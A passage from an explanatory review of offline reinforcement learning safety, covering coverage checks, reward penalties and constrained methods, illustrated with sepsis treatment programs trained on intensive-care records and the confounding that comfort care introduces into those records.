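Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, tested the effect on insulin dosing for simulated patients with diabetes. Reversing the reward labels did little harm until every label was wrong, which they connect to the pessimism of offline learning. However, their method also keeps doses close to those of a policy trained on a standard measure of glucose risk, so a sound specification was in place before they introduced the wrong labels.

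Agents seem to need a better reward when they are trained on broad data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied offline learning for scheduling problems and found an advantage in training on random solutions, but it shrank or reversed when the records were incomplete or the reward did not match the objective. When agents are trained on expert data, the reward may hardly matter. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses training with zero reward to check whether a dataset needs a reward.

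There is a similar puzzle in language models. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Two other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why. The training method may have amplified a useful habit, the model may have already seen the test problems, or stronger models may tolerate random rewards better.

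*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of the same model identical responses and identical random rewards, and the results still differed, so the gain from random rewards must depend partly on what the model has already learned. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards can help on a narrow set of problems if the model already favors the right answers, but hurt on a broad set. The mechanism probably differs from the one in the hopper, but these gains also seem to depend on good behavior that was already there.

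### What the safety result assumes

Li and colleagues also prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability visit only safe states, whatever the reward. The people or systems that produced the data need not have been safe, because someone can stop a run before it becomes dangerous or delete the dangerous part later.

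This is why Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper and walker data. Otherwise, lying on the ground would have counted as a supported state, and an agent could have stayed within the data by falling over. The deletion relied on a definition of falling that the simulator's designers had already written.

They also tried this approach on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleting every step with a safety cost and training ATAC on the rest. The agents stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets, while the best specialized safety method for each dataset did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, so deleting the unsafe steps was not always enough.

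### If the recordings had continued across the lava

Suppose the people recording the grid world had considered crossing lava normal and had let those 400 recordings run for all 20 steps, with the agents crossing the lava and reaching the key four steps sooner than the others. With zero reward and the same penalty as before, the lava route now scores −0.10 and the clean route −0.20, so the agent crosses the lava under the same rule that previously kept it out.

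The true reward would still correct this. Under it, the lava route gains 0.04 by saving four steps and 0.10 from smaller penalties, but loses 1 for touching lava. The correction works because 100 recordings show another way to the key. If all 500 had crossed the lava, any way around it would require unrecorded steps, which PEVI values at well below −1, so the agent would cross even with the right reward. The double robustness guarantee would not apply, because the data would not cover the best policy.

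Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not lead to the right behavior when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants. They give gender and racial bias as examples, and say that relabeling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct these biases.

### Removing the harm first

Safe-Support Q-Learning uses support as a safety constraint only after someone has separated safe states from unsafe ones. Lim and colleagues build the behavior policy by hand or by imitating a dataset that contains only safe transitions. The learned policy has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, but it replaces reward with estimated long-run value and starts from a base policy that someone has already checked for specified harms.

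Lim and colleagues tested one agent on crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, and gave zero probability to any action that led into a hole. Another agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The simulator ends a run when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees but does not define unsafe states, so they set the safety limit at 9 degrees. Among agents with the highest returns, theirs kept the pole closest to upright. But their agent was too cautious and performed poorly in the two settings that combined continuous control with a policy learned from data. They attribute this to errors in imitating the behavior policy. Such errors can also give unsafe states some probability, so the version that learns from data has no strict safety guarantee.

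A pole tilted at 10 degrees is unsafe by the researchers' rule but acceptable by the simulator's. Records of past runs could show how often poles at that angle went on to fall, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

In the invented hospital, even someone with the follow-up hearing tests would have to choose carefully which records to delete. Deleting every record of the older antibiotic would work, because the agent would then have good support only for the newer one. Deleting only the records of patients who lost their hearing would fail, because the older antibiotic would still be well supported. If 10% of its 540 patients lost their hearing, 486 records would remain, more than the newer antibiotic's 455, and none would show hearing loss.

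Deleting a fall from the simulated hopper's data also removes support for the action that caused it, because the hopper responds the same way each time. Patients respond differently to the same drug, so deleting the bad outcomes leaves the drug in the data and makes it look harmless. The safety theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the records reflect what each action really leads to.

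## Sepsis dosing learned from intensive-care records

Real hospital records raise the same problem as the invented hospital's 1,000, on a much larger scale. Researchers have used hundreds of thousands of decisions by intensive-care doctors to train programs to treat sepsis. Specialists later reviewed such records and found that, for patients with very low blood pressure, doctors made a choice the specialists consider dangerous slightly more than half the time.

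### Fluids, vasopressors and the AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection makes its own organs fail. Blood pressure can drop so far that the organs receive too little blood. To raise it, doctors give fluids (essentially sterile salt water) through a vein to increase the volume of blood, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional approach is to give fluids until they stop helping and then add vasopressors, aiming for a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) above 65 mmHg.

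Excess fluid builds up in the body and can contribute to organ failure, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Decades of research have not settled the right balance between the two, and specialists increasingly doubt that one target blood pressure suits every patient.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues argued in 2018 that usual practice was probably harming some patients. They built a program, the AI Clinician, to find better doses by offline reinforcement learning. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the program's data source, MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized records from more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston from 2001 to 2012. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083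 of these admissions.

The program divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and uses 48 measurements to sort each block into one of 750 patient states. It has 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors. The reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, is positive if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. The program estimates from the records how often each treatment leads from one state to another, and it recommends the treatments with the highest expected reward. On average, it recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

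The AI Clinician also has a coverage check. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues limited the program to decisions that doctors made relatively often, as they explained in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. They gave this restriction as an example of designing for patient safety, but stressed that the program was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

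### Four hazards in the doctors' own decisions

The restriction doesn't address dangerous treatments that doctors chose often. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), safety engineer Yan Jia noticed that no rule prevented the program from making obviously dangerous decisions. Jia then worked with the program's developers to write such rules.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports how often four hazards occurred among 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Clinical experts defined the hazards, which cover too little and too much of each treatment, and refined the definitions over several rounds. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how much fluid a patient is carrying.

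| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | Decisions in that condition | Doctors made the dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure under 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure over 95 mmHg | The maximum dose, over 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
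| Fluids withheld | Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, and central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluids | 661 | 356 (about 54%) |
| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg or more, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid, and central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more | The maximum dose, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The last column adds up to 22,489, but Festor and colleagues give a total of 21,489 and do not explain the gap. Some of it may come from decisions that fit two definitions. By either count, the doctors made one of the dangerous choices at slightly more than 2% of all decision points. This low rate is misleading because most patients at most times are in none of the four conditions.

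### Why a coverage check passes two of the hazards

Leaving low blood pressure untreated and giving too much fluid both have ample support in the data. Both would pass a check that accepts any treatment doctors chose at least 5% of the time for a given group of patients. Leaving low pressure untreated means giving no vasopressor, which matches at most five of the AI Clinician's 25 treatments, one for each level of fluids. At least one of those five must therefore account for 10.7% or more of the decisions for patients with low pressure. The maximum dose of fluids also matches five treatments, so at least one of them must account for 7.5% or more of the decisions for overloaded patients.

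A penalty based on the number of records gives the same answer. The simple penalty used for the invented hospital, 1 divided by the square root of the count, deducts 0.008 points for untreated low pressure and 0.017 for too much fluid, on a scale where a cure is worth 1. Neither deduction would change a decision unless the alternatives were almost tied.

Checks on whether the data support an action can disagree, as they do on the hazard of too much vasopressor. Doctors gave the maximum dose in 2.5% of decisions for patients with high blood pressure, so it would fail a test that requires 5%. But the database has so many of these patients that 2.5% amounts to 2,986 records, and the count-based penalty is only 0.018. A designer who happened to choose the 5% test would have blocked this hazard, because doctors mostly avoided it.

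In the worst version of the invented hospital, doctors had never used the better drug, but these records include alternatives to both hazardous choices. Doctors gave more than the minimal treatment in 13,459 of the low-pressure decisions, and less than the maximum fluid in 5,892 of the decisions for overloaded patients. A learner could therefore avoid both hazards using only treatments found in the data, provided that something steered it away from them.

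### What a 30-point penalty changed

The original reward already weakly discouraged dangerous choices, because a program that maximizes survival will avoid a hazard when the records link it to more deaths. The first AI Clinician was not given the four definitions, yet it made fewer dangerous choices than the doctors in three of the four conditions. The difference was not statistically significant for withheld fluids, with only 661 decisions to compare.

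Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, and retrained the program.

| Who decides | Dangerous choices | Change from the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| First AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 11.9% fewer |

The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because it was now treating some of the low blood pressure that the first version left untreated. But it still made 88% as many dangerous choices as the doctors did. Retraining removed 1,150 of the first version's 20,079 dangerous choices, and the penalty may not account for all of this reduction, since the researchers also switched to a different learning algorithm.

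So many remained partly because a penalty, like the one in the invented hospital, works only if it exceeds the harmful choice's combined advantage in recorded reward and familiarity. If survival is worth 100 points and death −100, a single 30-point penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. The recorded advantage of leaving a patient untreated can be even larger, for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

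Festor and colleagues found that the patients whom doctors left untreated at low blood pressure tended to be less ill, with lower scores for organ failure and lower lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Severity of illness is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 90% of the untreated patients in some patient state survived and only 70% of the treated ones did, purely because doctors treated the sicker patients. The untreated group averages 80 points and the treated group 40. Leaving the patient untreated still scores 50 after the penalty, so the program still recommends it.

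Grouping patients may weaken the penalty further. If the retrained program sorts patients into broad states as the original did, one state can contain some patients just below 55 mmHg and others just above, and the program makes the same recommendation for all of them. The penalty applies only to records below 55 mmHg. If those make up a fifth of the untreated records in the state, the average penalty is 6 points instead of 30.

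The size of the penalty also reflects the researchers' limited aim. They chose 30 points by trial and error and report that it was necessary and sufficient to change the program's policy, which is a much weaker requirement than eliminating the hazards. They suggest tuning the penalty further to balance safety against performance.

A designer could guarantee a count of zero dangerous choices by deleting the flagged treatments from the program's options. Whether patients would benefit depends on whether the definitions of a dangerous choice are right.

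### Flagged decisions that may have been correct

The University of York's account, which Festor and Komorowski wrote, describes the four scenarios as unquestionably dangerous. The paper is more careful, saying that doctors probably made some of the flagged decisions knowingly and for good reasons. For example, after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain, doctors may counteract narrowing of the brain's arteries by using vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. They may also have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise doing fairly well.

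Festor and colleagues also tried to exclude dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors deliberately left untreated, but they acknowledge that some remain in the data. These patients inflate the count of dangerous choices and distort what the program learns.

The database doesn't record the doctors' reasons, so nobody can tell how many of the 15,630 decisions were sound. But even if half of them were, the other 7,815 would still make up 27% of all decisions for patients with very low pressure, which is enough for the argument about coverage. The fluid hazard is harder to defend, because it applies only to patients who have adequate blood pressure and have already accumulated more than 10 liters of fluid. Doctors were more likely to make that choice when the patient was passing little urine. Festor and colleagues describe giving large volumes of fluid to such patients as a common decision,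 even though it may be harmful and fail to help the kidneys.

The four definitions reflect what experts approve of more than they measure harm. Festor and colleagues did not test whether patients did worse after the flagged decisions, because outcomes are hard to estimate from records that other decision-makers produced. In the terms used for the invented hospital, the experts would be somewhat more likely to endorse the retrained program's choices. Its developers have reasons to think these choices are also safer, but no direct evidence.

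Festor and colleagues also limited the list to four hazards that they could define with their data. They name several it omits, such as giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

### Separate limits on support and on harm

A designer who sets a fixed penalty has to guess how much it will change the learner's behavior. The designer can instead state the limit and have the learner find the best policy within it, a problem called a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version also caps the expected total of one or more other quantities.

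Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, applied this idea to 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Their method treats leaving the data and harming the patient as two different costs. For any quantity f, write the expected total over a patient's stay as

V_f(π) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + … ]

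where π is the treatment policy, s and a are the patient's state and the treatment at each step, and γ discounts later steps. The learner then solves:

maximize V_r(π)

subject to V_g(π) ≤ d_g

and V_cⱼ(π) ≤ dⱼ for each safety cost j

The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected reward r among those that rarely go outside the data and keep every safety cost below its limit.

The reward is 1 divided by the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. A fall in the score from 10 to 5 doubles the reward. One safety cost applies when oxygen saturation is below 92%, and a second applies when urine output is below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour, which is 35 mL an hour for a 70 kg patient. Both thresholds come from clinical guidance, so a different set of records would not change them.

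To enforce support, a component that Yan and colleagues call the guardian sets the cost g to 1 when a combination of state and treatment looks too unlike the records, and to 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the guardian estimates the density of recorded combinations around the new one and rejects the new one if the density is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that a chosen small share of the recorded combinations would also fail. Conservative Q-learning only discourages unfamiliar treatments, whereas the guardian also limits how often a policy takes patients into unfamiliar states.

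The two constraints work together. The learner uses a model of how patients respond, and that model is accurate only near the data. A policy could therefore appear to meet the safety ceilings by entering regions where the model's predictions are wrong. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying the guardian's constraint will, with high probability, stay within the supported region for a chosen number of steps. With enough data, and with the ceilings lowered slightly to allow for model errors, such a policy also meets the true safety limits and earns close to the best reward available within them.

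The guarantee covers only the specified costs. It also holds only on average, because V is an expected total over all patients. A policy can stay under the ceiling for low oxygen even if a few patients spend many hours below 92%, as long as the others rarely do.

### The guardian and the safety costs, apart and together

Yan and colleagues trained policies with neither constraint, with each alone, and with both. They tested the policies in a simulation that starts from real patients' conditions and predicts each next state from similar cases in the records. The table compares the policies with the doctors' usual care. "Agreement" is the share of decisions in which the policy's doses were close to the doctors', and "escalation" is how often the policy increased treatment when oxygen or urine output was too low.

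| Version | Agreement | Escalation | Simulated deaths | Low-oxygen states | Low-urine states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | About 0% | 2% | No estimate | 90.7% more | More |
| Guardian alone | 57% | 37% | 2.3% | Fewer | 19.0% fewer |
| Safety costs alone | About 0% | 50% | No estimate | Fewer | Fewer |
| Both | 55% | 45% | 1.4% | 49.8% fewer | 19.6% fewer |
| Usual care | | | 6.3% | | |

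The guardian alone reduced both kinds of unsafe state, although it had no information about oxygen or urine thresholds. For urine output, adding the safety costs improved the result only from 19.0% to 19.6%. This is evidence for staying near the data, and it fits the earlier observation that support protects against harms the decision-makers were already careful to avoid. Intensive-care staff monitor oxygen constantly and act when it drops, so long spells of low oxygen are presumably uncommon in the records, and a density check steers a policy away from uncommon states.

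Without the guardian, the version with safety costs alone reduced unsafe states in the simulation, but its doses were unlike anything a doctor would order. On average, its fluid dose changed about 76 times as much as the doctors' did from one four-hour block to the next. The records contain no information about what such swings would do to a patient, so the simulated improvement is little evidence that real patients would be safer. Yan and colleagues could not estimate deaths for either version without the guardian, because the simulated stays became unstable.

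Some other results count against treating agreement with doctors as a sign of safety. When Yan and colleagues added the guardian to conservative Q-learning, the resulting policy agreed with doctors 91% of the time, more often than any other policy they tested. It also reduced low-oxygen states the most, by 59.4%, but it produced more low-urine states than usual care. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on delayed effects of fluids, which are hard to learn without an explicit model of the patient.

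### Common practice and accepted practice

Yan and colleagues claim that the guardian does more than keep predictions accurate. They argue that because the records reflect what clinicians did, keeping a policy within the support "implicitly aligns the learned strategies with accepted medical practices". They assume that doctors' individual decisions are usually safe, and that the room for improvement lies in combining them into a better long-term plan.

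The counts from Festor and colleagues make that assumption hard to accept for every kind of decision. In the same database, doctors gave the maximum dose of fluids in more than a third of the decisions for patients who were already overloaded with fluid. According to the University of York's account, Festor and Komorowski call it well recognized that more fluid harms such patients. A treatment can therefore be common among doctors even though the profession, on reflection, opposes it.

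Yan and colleagues partly concede this. They justify their safety costs by noting that the training data might contain unsafe interventions, but the costs would be unnecessary if support in the data were enough. Their two costs could not express any of the four hazards, because all four depend on blood pressure, which is not among the 13 features that describe a patient in their method. The method does track accumulated fluid, but neither safety cost penalizes it.

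The urine cost might even encourage one of the hazards, because a policy that must keep urine output up may give more fluid to a patient who is passing little urine. Doctors tended to do the same when they gave too much fluid to overloaded patients. Yan and colleagues do not report whether this happened with their policy. One way to guard against it would be to add a third cost for high fluid doses in patients who have already accumulated more than 10 liters.

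### Estimating results without treating patients

None of these programs' scores come from treating anyone. The researchers relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how an untried policy would have performed. For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues used a method called weighted importance sampling. It keeps the recorded outcomes but gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would:

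estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Gᵢ is patient i's outcome. The weight wᵢ is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of giving the treatment the patient received divided by the doctors' probability of giving it. A patient gets a weight of zero if the doctor even once gave a treatment the new policy would never give. The average stay in the AI Clinician's data has about 14 steps. If doctors agreed with a fixed policy at 80% of steps, independently each time, only about 4% of stays would match from start to finish, and the estimate would depend only on those stays.

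The patients whose treatment matches the program's advice may also be unusual. Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the method evaluates this policy, it discards every patient who received a drug and so counts only the healthiest. They argue that the same bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's own high score, because the program recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their reply answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out subtler differences between patients whose treatment matched the program's advice and those whose treatment didn't.

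The safety study's estimates show how implausible such numbers can be. On the reward scale, the median estimate was 99.5 for the first AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that about 399 of every 400 patients survived, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died, when in the data fewer than a quarter did. Festor and colleagues point out that the estimates depend directly on the reward, and that the retrained program's score should drop because its reward includes penalties. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that avoiding some of the hazards only slightly reduced the program's own estimated reward.

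The estimated death rate under Yan and colleagues' method, 1.4% against 6.3% for usual care, has a similar weakness. The researchers trained and tested the program in the same kind of simulation, built from the records. If untreated patients in the records did well because they were less ill, the simulation reproduces that pattern as though going untreated had helped them. It also leaves out any harm that the 13 features do not capture.

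### Four-hour blocks that change the order of events

Timing errors can undermine both the policy and its evaluation. Sepsis programs usually divide records into four-hour blocks, as the AI Clinician and Yan and colleagues' method do. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 1 p.m., a doctor starts a vasopressor ten minutes later, and the pressure recovers by 2 p.m. In a block running from noon to 4 p.m., the average pressure may look normal, so the record seems to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient who didn't need one. If the program pairs each treatment with measurements from the previous block, the doctor appears to be responding to the morning's readings, and the drug appears to have caused the collapse.

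*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured the second problem in intensive-care records of patients on insulin. When a blood sugar reading preceded a change of dose within the same block, the recommended pairing reversed their order more than 70% of the time, even with one-hour blocks, and longer blocks made this worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

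They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with diabetes, where they could test each policy directly and compare the result with its estimated performance. Policies trained on data grouped into four-hour blocks all did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Off-policy evaluation on the grouped data predicted 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's performance for policies that actually only matched the clinician or did worse. On the original timings, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

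The result concerns insulin, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may exaggerate the damage, because it has fewer measurements than a real ward and spaces decisions at random. But the practice they tested is common. Of the 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare that they reviewed, 43 had converted their data to evenly spaced time steps. Forty-five had evaluated their programs only on past records, and three had run a trial with patients.

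Records averaged into four-hour blocks contain combinations that never occurred, which weakens a defense based on support. A guardian trained on them may accept a vasopressor for a patient with normal pressure because the table contains many such rows, even if every one of those patients was in crisis when the doctor acted. A specification applied to the blocks can also miss hazards. A patient who spends one hour at 45 mmHg and three at 75 averages 67.5, well above the 55 mmHg threshold that defines untreated low pressure.

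Shorter time steps may help. Sun reports in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall and were the most stable. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timings and using methods that allow irregular gaps between decisions. The recorded support would then at least match what doctors did and when they did it.

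## Withdrawal of treatment from dying patients, learned as care

Intensive-care doctors sometimes reduce a vasopressor because the patient is recovering, and sometimes because the patient is dying and treatment now aims only at comfort. Both decisions look the same in a table of doses. Stopping the drug may be right for the dying patient, but a program that copies the decision could stop it for someone the doctors are trying to save.

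Unlike the recorded practices in the earlier cases, which harmed the people who received them, the practice here often matched what patients wanted. In *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2025) followed 109 seriously ill patients for up to six months. Of the 50 who died, 42 were receiving care at death that matched their documented goals.

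### How a change of purpose distorts the records

*Physician perspectives and compliance with patient advance directives* explains that when a patient moves to "comfort measures only", doctors stop every treatment that does not relieve discomfort. Such decisions precede many deaths in intensive care. *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death* (Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,436 patients in the MIMIC-III database who died within 30 days of admission. Fewer than 1% died after a failed resuscitation, which suggests that most died after doctors ended curative treatment.

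Patients with very high lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, are more likely to die and so more likely to move to comfort care. The purpose of care is then a confounder. Suppose there are 100 patients at each of two lactate levels:

| | Moderate lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Treated for survival | 90 patients, dose 10 | 60 patients, dose 12 |
| In comfort care | 10 patients, dose 0 | 40 patients, dose 0 |
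| Average dose | 9.0 | 7.2 |

When lactate is high, doctors give 20% more of the drug to the patients they are trying to save, yet the average dose falls by 20%. A model that minimizes squared error learns the average dose, so it would learn to give less of the drug as lactate rises.

A dispute over the AI Clinician concerned a similar gap in the data. Its critics published the record of a patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed at 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while doctors barely increased the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues replied that external factors probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training data.

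### Two models and three audits

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) use "Toxic Mimicry" to mean a program's learning a harmful pattern of this kind as good treatment. They trained two models on MIMIC-III sepsis records. Each takes up to 24 hours of a patient's data, in four-hour blocks, and outputs doses of fluids and vasopressor.

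One model, MedDT, imitates doctors. It predicts their next doses from the patient's condition, the earlier doses and a number representing the patient's future outcome, and it is trained only to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the doses doctors gave. The other, HCT-RL, does not use earlier doses as input. It learns partly from a reward and partly by imitation, and it includes conservative Q-learning, one of the out-of-distribution defenses described earlier. It also gives less weight to decisions that were common for patients in a similar condition, which Ren and Liao intended to reduce the influence of withdrawals.

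The imitator scored better on the standard measures. Its mean squared error was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and off-policy evaluation estimated its value at 65.3, against 63.4. A model that sees earlier doses can achieve a low error more easily, because it can often predict the next dose by repeating the last one. Agreement with clinicians remains a common measure of quality. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which presents another offline method, reports it alongside policy quality and safety.

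Ren and Liao instead propose the counterfactual clinical audit. They alter measurements in real patients' records and check whether the recommended doses change as medical guidelines imply they should. The table gives the three audits and their results on MIMIC-III.

| Audit | Change to the records | Desired response | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious robustness | Random noise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function | Little change in doses | Average change of 0.060 | Average change of 0.032 |
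| Causal trend | Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to very high | More treatment at higher levels | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose by about 10% |
| Contextual scissor probe | Blood pressure lowered, either alone or with heart rate and lactate rising | Vasopressor rises faster when all three worsen | Almost no difference | Rose faster |

The lactate audit also included a rank correlation, which is +1 if treatment rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. It was −0.67 for the imitator and +1.00 for HCT-RL.

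Ren and Liao then ran two of the audits on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital, without retraining the models. The average response to creatinine noise was 0.062 for the imitator and 0.003 for HCT-RL. When heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure, the imitator recommended less vasopressor than when blood pressure fell alone, while HCT-RL recommended more. They report no MIMIC-IV result for the lactate audit, the most direct test for Toxic Mimicry.

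### Other explanations for the falling doses

Ren and Liao attribute the imitator's behavior to comfort care, but they did not test this by removing comfort-care patients and retraining. Their data preparation follows the AI Clinician's and may already have removed the clearest cases. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) reports that the AI Clinician's code excludes patients who received vasopressors, were off them when the data ended, and died within 24 hours. That rule keeps patients who lived longer and those whose doctors reduced the drug without stopping it.

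The lactate audit also tests the models on inputs outside their data. It raises lactate to as much as five standard deviations above average, holds it there for the whole period, and leaves every other measurement unchanged. Few real patients look like that, so the response may partly reflect poor extrapolation. Ren and Liao acknowledge that they assume biomarkers can vary independently. Their measure of treatment in this audit combines fluids and vasopressor, so a 15% fall does not show how much of each the model withdrew.

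The comparison covers only two architectures, and the lactate and blood-pressure results come from one training run of each. The two models differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what made HCT-RL respond better. The weighting meant to suppress withdrawals is a doubtful explanation because it favors rare decisions. Where withdrawal is the less common choice, as at both lactate levels in the invented example, the weighting could give withdrawal more influence.

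A simpler feature of the training might explain part of the result. In the imitation part of HCT-RL's training, an error counts 21 times as much when the recorded dose is above 0.01. In the invented example, that weighting changes the average doses from 9.0 and 7.2 to about 9.9 and 11.6, so a 20% fall becomes a 17% rise. The model would need no information about the purpose of care to produce this rise, because patients who received nothing would have almost no effect on its training, including those who were well enough not to need treatment.

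### Whether more treatment at higher lactate is right

Ren and Liao's lactate audit relies on the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of specialists. The group suggests adjusting early treatment to bring high lactate down, but rates this as a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence.

The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, published in 2019, tested that approach in 424 patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses. Doctors adjusted treatment to lower lactate in one group and to reach a normal capillary refill time, which is how quickly color returns to a fingertip after being pressed, in the other. After 28 days, 43.4% of the lactate group had died, compared with 34.9% of the capillary refill group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), though a later Bayesian reanalysis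 put the probability of a benefit above 90%. Lactate can stay high after circulation has recovered, so doctors who wait for it to fall may keep giving fluid the patient no longer needs. The lactate group did receive more fluid in the first eight hours.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, published in 2025, compared a personalized protocol based on capillary refill with usual care in 1,467 patients. About 26.5% of patients died in each group, but those on the protocol needed organ support for less time. The trial does not settle the dispute over lactate, because usual care was not the same as lactate guidance.

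These results weaken the audit's standard for a good response. A model that ignored lactate and responded to capillary refill would fail the lactate audit, yet it might treat patients better than one that passed. Komorowski and colleagues note evidence that improving other short-term targets, namely blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation, can worsen long-term survival. Ren and Liao describe their audits as a necessary safety screen that cannot prove a policy improves outcomes, but the lactate audit may not even be necessary. The trials don't justify the imitator's behavior, though, because both compared ways of restoring circulation and neither tested giving less treatment as lactate rises.

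### Why support cannot separate the two purposes

In the invented example, 40% of the recorded decisions at high lactate are to give no drug. That easily passes a rule requiring at least 5%. If s is everything the model knows about the patient, the behavior policy's probability of giving no drug is:

π_b(no drug | s) = P(comfort | s) × π_b(no drug | s, comfort) + P(survival | s) × π_b(no drug | s, survival)

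With the invented numbers, this is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Only this total is available to the model. If the records included each patient's purpose of care, giving no drug would have no support in the data for patients being treated for survival. An ordinary coverage check would then block that choice for them and allow it for patients in comfort care.

Physical measurements are a poor substitute for that information. Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, compared deaths among 136,236 admissions with the predictions of a standard severity score, which implicitly assumes full treatment. Patients with an order for comfort measures in the first day died 1.87 times as often as predicted, while those receiving full treatment died 0.62 times as often. Even after balancing the measured differences between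 patients, the 20% of units that limited treatment most often did so 2.89 times as often as the 20% that did so least. A model trained at one hospital could learn that hospital's habits of limiting treatment as if they were responses to illness.

### Finding the purpose of care

Ren and Liao's statement that historical intensive-care records have no goal-of-care labels is too strong for MIMIC-III as a whole. *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (2018) extracted patients' code status (recorded instructions about resuscitation and other limits on treatment) from that dataset. The hospital's ordering system also records comfort-measures-only orders and their times, according to *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, a study of patients admitted there in 2019 and 2020.

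The most common such instruction, a do-not-resuscitate order, is a poor label for comfort care, because a patient may refuse resuscitation but still want vasopressors. Auriemma and colleagues divided their patients' care into 398 periods, separated by documented discussions of goals. An order against resuscitation or intubation appeared in 65 of these periods, but reviewers judged only 22 of the 65 to be comfort-focused. All 35 periods with an order for comfort care alone were comfort-focused, but 36 of the 71 comfort-focused periods had no such order.

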